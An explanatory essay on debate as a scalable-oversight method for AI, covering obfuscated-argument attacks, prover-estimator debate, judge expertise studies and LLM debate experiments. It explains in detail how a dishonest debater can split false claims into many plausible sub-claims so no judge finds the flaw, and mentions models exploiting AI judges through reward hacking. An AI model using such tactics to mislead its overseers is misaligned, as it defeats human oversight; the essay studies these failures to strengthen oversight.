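The debaters and judge in these examples shared most of their English. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked what a weak party could learn from a powerful one if they had no common language. They imagined Alice, an extraterrestrial, sending radio messages to Bob, a human.

Bob can't be certain what all of Alice's words mean. If she swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on for every related word, the two might have a sensible conversation without noticing. Juba and Sudan therefore ask whether Bob gets what he wanted from the conversation. In their model, he wants the answer to a problem he can't solve in polynomial time.

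Alice counts as helpful if she would reliably help some other listener, no more powerful than Bob, to solve such problems, whatever messages she had received before. The last condition excludes an Alice who knows every answer but reverses some of them according to secret coin flips. Her answers would be useless to anyone who didn't know the flips.

Bob tries one possible interpretation of Alice's language after another. He uses each one to question her and tests her answers with an interactive proof. If the interpretation is wrong, the proof will almost certainly fail, and he tries the next. If the proof succeeds, he can accept the answer. The proof's soundness protects him from both Alice's lies and misunderstandings.

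Juba and Sudan prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE if Alice is helpful and powerful enough. They also prove that Bob can't go beyond PSPACE if he must handle every possible language, because for any method he uses, some helpful Alice would mislead him. PSPACE is also the limit for a judge who understands a single expert perfectly but doesn't trust them.

The method can be extremely slow. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a 40-bit password. Bob may have to try about 1.1 trillion passwords before she replies. Juba and Sudan use an example like this to show that the time needed must grow exponentially with the length of the instructions for talking to Alice, unless all PSPACE problems are much easier than people think.

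### Knowing whether it worked

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) extended this approach to other goals. In one example, a computer has to print a picture but doesn't know which file format the printer uses. It can try each format and check what comes out.

*Sensing* is the user's ability to check for progress. It must be *safe*, meaning that it eventually gives a warning whenever the user is making no progress. It must also be *viable*, meaning that for every helpful partner, some way of communicating achieves the goal without setting off warnings. If both conditions hold, the user can achieve the goal with any helpful partner by trying different ways of communicating and dropping each one that produces a warning.

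A revised version, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), shows that sensing is also necessary for one-shot goals, where the user has a single limited exchange and must know by the end whether it succeeded. A judge who has to give one verdict is in this position and has no room for early mistakes. Someone who prints pages indefinitely can sometimes manage without sensing, because a few spoiled pages at the start don't matter.

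The judge of the iceberg debate could observe the answer directly by letting the air out of a real iceberg, or a large ice cube, and watching the water. The judge would then not need to know what "displacement" meant, and would discover any misunderstanding of the word that affected the verdict. A consistent swap of "left" and "right" might never be noticed, but it would not change what happened to the water.

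A common vocabulary isn't necessary if the judge can test the result, though it saves a great deal of time. Each bit of the 40-bit password that Bob already knows halves his search, so if he knows 30 bits, he has only 1,024 possibilities left to try. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) similarly shows that communication can be efficient if the two parties' expectations about how others are likely to communicate overlap even slightly. A human expert and a layperson usually have far more in common than this.

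For many questions, such as what caused Bob the electrician's cancer, the judge has no result to test. Cross-examination can partly substitute for one because the judge can look for contradictions between answers, but the judge has to be able to recognise them. One reader of Barnes and colleagues' proposal noted that "dog" and "canine" should usually count as the same answer. Most people know that. But if a physicist describes the iceberg's weight first as mass times gravity and later as the force it exerts downwards, few people would know whether the meaning has changed, or whether the tiny difference matters to the water level. The judge needs enough background to answer both questions, or an honest expert who can supply it in terms that don't need clarifying again.

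## When the expert's reasons do not break into steps a layperson can check

Even an honest expert who uses every word in only one sense may be unable to show a layperson why an answer is right. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, in physics debates that already had fixed rounds and cross-examination. They concluded that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write out an argument that would make a layperson who checks every step equally confident.

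### Concepts that replace long arguments

A physicist can settle the ice cube question in a few lines with the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Without the principle, the physicist has to explain that pressure rises with depth, that the water therefore pushes up on the underside of the ice, and that this push equals the weight of the displaced water whatever the shape of the ice. Each of these claims needs its own support. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument like this for a puzzle called "Three bergs". That part had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a claim a judge could rule on. If the judge had ruled on one of the other branches, the honest debater would probably have lost.

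Experts also trust some of their concepts because of experience. Suppose a doctor glances at a rash and says it is measles, and laboratory tests have confirmed 90 of the doctor's last 100 such diagnoses. The doctor can reasonably be 90% confident about this one, but may not know which features of the rash led to the diagnosis. A list of symptoms written for a layperson could easily be less reliable than the doctor's glance.

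To persuade a layperson, the expert has to replace such shortcuts with explicit steps, and small doubts about the steps add up. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 37% sure that all of them hold (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the honest debater could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of a single claim, and they thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

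### A flaw that neither expert can find

A dishonest expert can also build a long argument out of plausible steps. In an *obfuscated argument*, both experts know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors besides itself.

Both experts know that it does, because there are quick tests for this. One uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. The test doesn't show that 91 is 7 times 13. A computer can run such tests on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows how to factor such numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

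The dishonest expert says that RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none from *X* up to its square root. (A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root.) The expert chooses *X* so that the two claims are equally likely to be false. The honest expert knows that one of them is false but has to guess which to attack, and the dishonest expert then splits the range covered by that claim in the same way.

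After ten splits, the honest expert has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having chosen the range that contains the factor. After about a thousand, the range has narrowed to a single number. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it and almost certainly finds a remainder, so the dishonest expert wins. Bob, by contrast, could catch Alice's miscount of the primes up to 15 because he always knew which half was wrong.

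The same trick works for any false answer *F* in formal logic. The dishonest expert picks a statement *A* that both experts think is 50% likely to be true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Since *F* is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the false claim is "if *A*, then *F*". Otherwise, it is "*A*".

To defend "*A*", the dishonest expert picks another such statement, *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". When *A* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. The expert can split "if *A*, then *F*" in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, so as far as anyone can tell, each is 99.9% likely to be true.

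The dishonest expert looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim has to support the answer and sound like something an honest expert would say. After repeating this enough times, the expert has either been defending a true claim all along or collected enough false premises to defend a false one easily. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

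Checking steps at random is little help. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the judge would need to check 950.

### What the judge sees

Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. In both cases, one expert says a fatal flaw is unlikely, and the opposing expert says there must be one but can't say where. The opposing expert's failure to find a flaw is evidence for the argument only if that expert would probably have found one had it existed.

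In the RSA-2048 dispute, the honest expert could point out that examining the proof that the primality test works is much easier than finding the factors. If the judge is convinced, the dishonest expert's failure to find a mistake in the proof becomes good evidence that there is none, whereas the honest expert's failure to find a factor is hardly evidence of anything.

Barnes and Christiano found no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones in physics. Obfuscated arguments don't follow the reasoning an expert would use to reach the answer, but honest ones may not either, because they have to spell out intuitions for a layperson. Many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step, as obfuscated ones do.

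A reader suggested that the honest expert could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was suspicious. The researchers replied that an expert's suspicion may come from a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. Such a feeling is hard to defend in a debate. The reader also asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments. The researchers had not tested this systematically, so the flaws may be less well hidden than they seemed to the participants.

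### Judges who see one step each

Even a short argument can lose something when people judge it in pieces. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this in an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it.

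In Ought's method, called *factored evaluation*, each judge saw only one step. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim and were told to assume its sub-claims were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step was likely, based on the judges' combined ratings.

Judges who saw only the main claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews. Ought then analysed 2,722 judgments about 49 reviews. Factored evaluation accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%, when Ought combined the ratings using the best settings it could find afterwards. With other settings, accuracy dropped to 59% or 55%. Judges' ratings of the same step differed so much that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

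One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence of their age was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could convey it. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One review had a paragraph about the small cruelties that a decent woman suffers in silence. The paragraph suggests that the reviewer liked the film, but only when read as a whole.

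Ought thought that arguments with more steps would help. They might, since several quotations together could establish the activists' age. But more steps also give a judge more chances to reject a sound step. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, and a claim passes only when every step is accepted, a true claim with four sound steps passes 66% of the time and one with 20 passes only 12% of the time.

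These judges lacked only information, which reading the review would have given them. Reading the whole case file would not give a layperson a doctor's ability to recognize rashes.

### Writing out the whole argument

The limit to MA that Barnes and Christiano described means that the experts must be able to write out the complete argument in terms the judge understands, using the computing power they have. The researchers had hoped that debaters might explore a few branches of an argument far too large to write out, and so show that the rest could be trusted.

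The limit still allows arguments that no person could read in full. One AI system might write a million steps, and another could search them for a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyzes what this makes possible. In the simplest version, the judge rules only on the step that Bob disputes, as in the debate about a million-step calculation.

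*Doubly efficient* means that the method limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem directly, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The liar in the RSA-2048 debate would lose because ruling out the possible factors one by one would take more lines than anyone could write.

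Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human raters who disagree with one another. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

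Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long review. Suppose that changing each probability by at most some small amount changes the probability of a given final answer by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*², which removes the advantage for an argument in which every step matters.

The fixed number can also be very large. Even with *K* = 1, the published rules would require about 20 million verdicts on the disputed study, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. A better procedure might need fewer, but any procedure would need hundreds of thousands of verdicts to detect such a small difference.

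Alice also has to know a complete argument that a person could check. If she is a programmer, she has to document how and why every part of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance may have no such argument to write down.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how their truth or falsity might be correlated. He doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right, and breaks that sub-claim into further ones.

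The protocol checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. It draws random verdicts on the new sub-claims from his probabilities, then computes whether those verdicts would make the larger claim true (1) or false (0). Alice's score rises by the difference between this result and Bob's earlier estimate if she named the right direction, and falls by that amount if she named the wrong one. Bob's score changes by the opposite amount. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw. Alice's starting score depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

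Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess which one and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he instead gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim a probability of 90%, and adds that exactly one sub-claim is false.

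Alice picks a sub-claim and says that its 90% probability is too low, and a person then checks the sub-claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets nothing at the start, because Bob's first estimate contradicts her answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, who can keep her average gain from such bets close to zero, whatever her strategy. They compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice's code has a bug that neither of them can find, Bob can doubt her claims, and she can't reliably show which of his doubts are unreasonable.

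### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can also use this tactic against a true claim. Suppose all ten of Alice's sub-claims are true, and Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but only 10 percentage points off on each part. If Alice has to split a sub-claim into ten more, he can spread the error again, and after six layers his estimates are off by one in a million. An honest Alice would win very little by pointing out an error that small.

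Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however those errors are correlated. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which say that a drug works, ρ is 4. To deny that majority, Bob has to lower his probabilities for the favourable studies by an average of about 25 percentage points. After six layers like this, his error is still at least 1 in 4,096.

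The payments grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice earns more when she exposes Bob's error than she could have lost earlier. With *d* layers, an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every sub-claim correctly, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. An Alice who answers only a fraction *a* of questions correctly earns at most *a*/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

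The bound on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not her argument is stable. An honest Alice does need a stable argument, because otherwise Bob can doubt a true conclusion with little penalty. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate avoids the question, because it doesn't reward a false claim supported by an unstable argument and may not reward a true one either.

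The method in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses only one expert and has a similar limit. It works if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the expert's answers wrong. Suppose an expert relies on 1,000 answers and the conclusion would hold with up to 50 of them wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 50 answers must be wrong, and checking 59 at random will find a wrong one at least 95% of the time. But when the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all.

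Chen and colleagues suggest asking a question in several wordings, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This removes occasional slips, but not a mistake most people would make, such as thinking the water level falls when the ice melts.

### What remains unsolved

It isn't clear how many true claims have stable arguments. A literature review of many separate studies might be stable, but a mathematical proof usually fails if a single step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that experts could give the exact parts of an argument to a proof checker such as Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would not cover arguments in which every step matters but nobody can state the steps exactly, as in much of the iceberg debate.

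Bob's task is also harder than it looks. The bound on his work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each layer. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 60-digit number for the 66 papers in Alice's literature review. The proof constructs Bob's estimates using the true answers, so the theorem shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to build one. The theorem also applies to average results over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the verdict on any particular one.

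The theory is recent, and the first version of its main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and corrected. The same three worked on the newer rules by Li and colleagues, which let Bob reject an argument as too sensitive. Those rules give a guarantee for each question, and Bob has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion but doesn't have to know whether they are true. The newer rules work for the same class of stable arguments, so fragile ones still fail.

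Training may not find the strategies that the theorems describe. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate, with tasks that required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but the models learned degenerate or uninformative strategies. One failed attempt doesn't refute theorems about the best possible play, but the method has yet to achieve in practice what they predict.

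Ordinary debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, found that training with two opposing AI systems made a model less likely to exploit an AI judge's mistakes on mathematics problems. All the problems had known answers, so we can't infer much from the result about experts who rely on intuition.

### Patterns, taste and forecasts

None of these methods gives an expert a checkable argument where there was none. In its 2025 outline of how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that a system may have difficulty turning knowledge it holds as rules of thumb into deductive arguments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, because AI systems get much of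 their knowledge from patterns in data and a theory that covers only explicit reasoning will leave a lot of it out.

Sometimes a judge can check a learned pattern by its results. The layperson can pick some of the doctor's past diagnoses at random and compare them with the laboratory reports, without learning anything about rashes. The argument is also stable, because one mistaken diagnosis hardly changes the record. But the layperson must still decide whether the new patient resembles the earlier ones. If the rash is on a newborn and all the earlier patients were older children, it may take a doctor to know whether the difference matters.

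Taste in choosing an approach is harder to check. A physicist who says one method will be cleaner than another may be right, but people usually try only the recommended method. If it works, nobody learns whether the other would have worked better. A judge could ask for both methods to be tried on a sample of problems, which might be practical for textbook puzzles but not for research projects that take years.

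A forecast can be clearly checked against what happens, but only after the judge has to decide. Barnes and Christiano show how the wrong scoring rule can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and one expert says 98% while another says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident expert wins 98% of the time. They instead use a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest forecast scores better on average.

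Over 100 independent forecasts like this, there is an 87% chance that at least one event fails to happen. If the overconfident expert were right, that chance would be 1%, so a judge with a long record can usually tell the two apart. A single forecast about something new, such as the effects of a technology nobody has used before, may have no comparable record. The judge can still check the facts and calculations behind the forecast, but not the expert's sense of how much weight to give them.

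## How much teaching or fact-checking the judge needs

A judge who lacks background could study the subject before hearing the expert, or look things up while listening, but every bit of extra knowledge might not make the judge more accurate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate might have a threshold of judge ability, above which debaters win by helping judges see past their errors and biases, and below which they win by exploiting them. Irving and Askell offer this only as an intuition, and add that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. A little knowledge could also be worse than none, if it makes judges more confident before it makes them more accurate.

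### Ten years among physicists

In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops and talked physics with them over meals. He couldn't do their calculations, help build the detectors or contribute to their papers. But in 2000 he could hold a heated technical argument with the director of LIGO, the American detector project, about whether the physicists had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build detectors 4 kilometres long.

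Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability *interactional expertise*. They argue that people can learn to understand a practice by talking with its practitioners for long enough, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. The boldest form of their hypothesis is that such a person could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, though they accept that this may be wrong. They also warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people use the term to justify joining a technical debate without showing that they have the expertise.

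Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a test of his own expertise. He answered seven technical questions set by a gravitational-wave physicist, and so did a second physicist from the field. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked the wrong person.

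A judge only needs the ability to assess answers, though, not to produce them. Collins tested this ability too when he repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions. The respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four groups of markers saw the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points, so the highest possible total was 32. The average totals were as follows.

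| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues marks 8 to 10 points higher than those they gave the other physicists and the social scientists. The social scientists who knew Collins's work marked the gravitational-wave physicists 4 to 7 points higher, and the two who didn't know it gave everyone nearly the same mark. Here a moderate amount of background was clearly better than none, although two people per group is a tiny sample.

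Judges who knew a neighbouring subject were less reliable. Collins also asked two physicists from a university that did little work on gravitational waves to score the four groups. One gave the specialists 25 points and the other groups 18 or 19, while the second gave all four groups between 17 and 19.

Collins had spent less time with the physicists since the mid-2000s, and this led him to mark correct answers as wrong on a question about the advantages of building a detector underground. He thought the main advantage was escaping changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air around, which had been the right answer ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins's investigation began because he believed the physicists had got this question wrong. Someone who had never studied the subject would have had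 no reason to overrule them.

Collins thinks he could catch up on technical points like this in a short conversation. He finds it harder to replace his knowledge of the people in the field. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he claimed to have found years before. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. To an outsider, the paper looks like work that could win a Nobel Prize. In two days of emails about the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015, Collins roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take the senders he didn't know.

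### A course in economics for federal judges

Many American federal judges have spent two weeks learning economics. Antitrust cases, which concern mergers, monopolies and price fixing, often depend on conflicting testimony from economists. An American Bar Association task force surveyed 42 antitrust economists, and only 24% thought that judges usually understood the economic issues.

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classed a case as complex if the written decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "econometrics", "regression" or "expert report", which gave 222 complex cases and 492 simple ones. They also checked whether the judge had already taken a basic economics course at the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University. They had no independent record of which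 decisions were correct, so they used appeals as a sign that one side, usually advised by its own economists, thought the judge had made a mistake.

Parties appealed 22.7% of the 97 decisions by trained judges and 35.5% of the 617 by untrained ones. Part of this difference arose because the untrained group included all 73 decisions by the Federal Trade Commission's own judges, and parties appealed 92% of those. Baye and Wright therefore controlled for the type of case, the plaintiff, the court and the year. In simple cases, the appeal rate was still about 10 percentage points lower for trained judges, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. They found the same pattern when they looked only at the ordinary federal courts.

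In complex cases, training had no detectable effect on appeals. With all the controls, the best estimate was that trained judges faced 9 points more appeals, but the data are consistent with anything from about 15 points fewer to 32 points more. So basic training can't be counted on in hard cases, though the study doesn't show that it is useless there. Practice was no substitute, since judges who had written more antitrust opinions did not face noticeably fewer appeals.

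Appeals are a rough measure of mistakes. A party may appeal because a lot of money is at stake, and a judge who has learned to write like an economist may discourage appeals without deciding any better. Reversals by a higher court would be more convincing evidence, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion. Higher courts reversed 3 of the 22 appealed decisions by trained judges and 52 of the 219 by untrained ones.

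### A teacher can also steer

Henry Manne started the same centre's course in 1976, and corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. He later said he had raised funds from large companies by stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law. The lecturers included conservative and liberal economists, but one lecturer, George Priest, recalled that the liberals had to teach subjects far from their own. By the early 1990s, almost half of all working federal judges had attended the course.

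*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The course was usually full and took judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so trained judges are unlikely to have simply received different cases.

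After the course, appeal judges used more economics vocabulary in their opinions. The average shift was about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical opinion to about the 62nd percentile of earlier ones. The judges also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Trial judges sent a larger share of convicted defendants to prison, an increase of about 6 percentage points. The increase was 8 points for crimes that didn't involve drugs and about 4 points for drug crimes, though the drug-crime increase could have been chance. The smaller figure is interesting because one of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, used to begin by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

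Some of these results are fragile. Judges had been voting against the agencies *less* often in the three years before attending, so their votes were already changing. This pattern disappears in some versions of the analysis, but the effect on votes also disappears when judges with more cases are given more weight. Even so, judges' language, votes and sentences all changed soon after the course, and selection is unlikely to explain all of that.

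These data can't show whether the new rulings were better. If economics shows that a regulation does more harm than good, a judge who learns economics should vote against it more often. But a judge who picked up the teacher's politics along with the economics might do the same. The judge would struggle to tell which had happened, because that takes the knowledge the course was meant to provide.

Ash and colleagues also looked for statistical language in the opinions and found no increase, and perhaps a slight fall. The judges seem to have learned a way of thinking about cases without learning how to check an economist's calculations. This would explain why the course had no detectable effect in antitrust cases with complex evidence. It also matters when an expert fills gaps in the judge's background during an argument, because that expert is teaching the judge while having an interest in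 the verdict. In the debate about quantum computers, Blue could object when Red misdescribed something. The judges on Manne's course heard economists who disagreed on some things, but nobody had the job of challenging the lecturer on behalf of the labour agencies.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

An expert whose advantage lies in intuition may not be able to teach the judge through lectures. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, but it can't explain its moves in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of its ideas to four grandmasters, three of whom were rated above 2700, among the best players in the world.

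The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves, and if it contained something that did not appear in human games. They then made a set of chess puzzles from each remaining pattern. A grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four patterns, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had considered, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

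The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. The sample is small, and no group tried both sets without the teaching, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. But the grandmasters may have learned more than their scores suggest, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

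In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it threatened a knight and tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the good square. The pawn move weakened the defence around the opponent's king. In one line of play, this made it worthwhile to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster understood the idea after reading the continuations. On the four puzzles for this pattern, the grandmaster went from no correct answers to two.

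A dozen or so worked examples can narrow an ability gap, at least for learners who are already close to the expert's level. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation and had to work out the general idea themselves. A beginner who saw the same positions would probably notice only that a bishop had moved. The method also teaches people to agree with AlphaZero, because a move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it. That is reasonable in chess, where the program's results show how strong it is. A judge taught this way by an expert whose reliability is in doubt might learn the expert's mistakes.

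### Explanations that are easy to read

Most people who want background on a scientific question read something written for the public. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople either popular science articles or articles with more scientific detail, then asked for their opinions and how confident they were. Readers of the popular articles were more confident in their judgment and more willing to go against the experts. The researchers call this the *easiness effect*.

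One likely reason is the style of writing. A popular article leaves out most complications and states its conclusions firmly, whereas a scientific paper includes many probabilities and reservations. Readers who find the text easy may conclude that the question is easy too. In some of the experiments, researchers warned readers that the subject was complex and controversial, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

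These experiments measured confidence, so they don't show that easy texts made people's verdicts less accurate. If the article is right, a confident reader will be right too. But confident readers may stop asking questions, and a judge's questions often expose gaps in an expert's argument. Anyone who explains background to a layperson has to make it readable, and an expert who wants to mislead has an extra reason to do so. An honest expert can say which parts are difficult or disputed, but may then sound less sure than an opponent who doesn't.

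### Looking things up

A judge who can look up facts has less need to learn the subject, and sometimes a single fact is enough. Irving and Askell built a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can draw rectangles on the picture and describe what is inside them, truthfully or not. At the end, each can reveal one pixel, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true.

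In their example, the honest debater marks a dog's floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that the head should then be next to the ear, but there is only brick there. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge at a certain place, but the whole area is one colour. The liar gives up, because revealing a pixel there would settle the matter.

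In informal play, the honest debater usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against reading much into this, because the judge can spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not. Still, the game shows how much a single fact can help the judge when the honest debater chooses which fact the judge sees and both debaters have already agreed on what it would mean.

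Searching without that kind of help is much harder. David Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to have answers that are hard to find online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted web access, spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right. Experts in the field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised.

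Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, since 12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% is 34%. By the same reasoning, the experts knew about 53%. However much the non-experts knew at the start, they were still far behind the experts after half an hour of searching.

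The test used questions chosen to resist searching, so the result shows little about ordinary questions, many of which a search would settle in a minute. The non-experts also had nobody to tell them what to look for. A page about the right chemical reaction doesn't much help someone who doesn't know which reaction the question is about, but an expert could name the reaction in one sentence.

### A few facts can be worse than none

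In 2026 a researcher directly tested how a judge's accuracy changes with the number of facts it can check. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their governments, histories and unresolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The researcher wanted questions that required combining several facts and left some real uncertainty. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The blockade cut the state off from tin but pushed it into making iron, and the rival lost 60% of its toll income.

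Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized language model, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. There were three debates per question, for a total of 318. The judge was either another copy of the same model or Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one. Neither judge had seen the description, but each could submit statements to a fact-checker, also a copy of the larger model, which replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed" according to whether the text supported them. The table gives the share of debates that the liar won.

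| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

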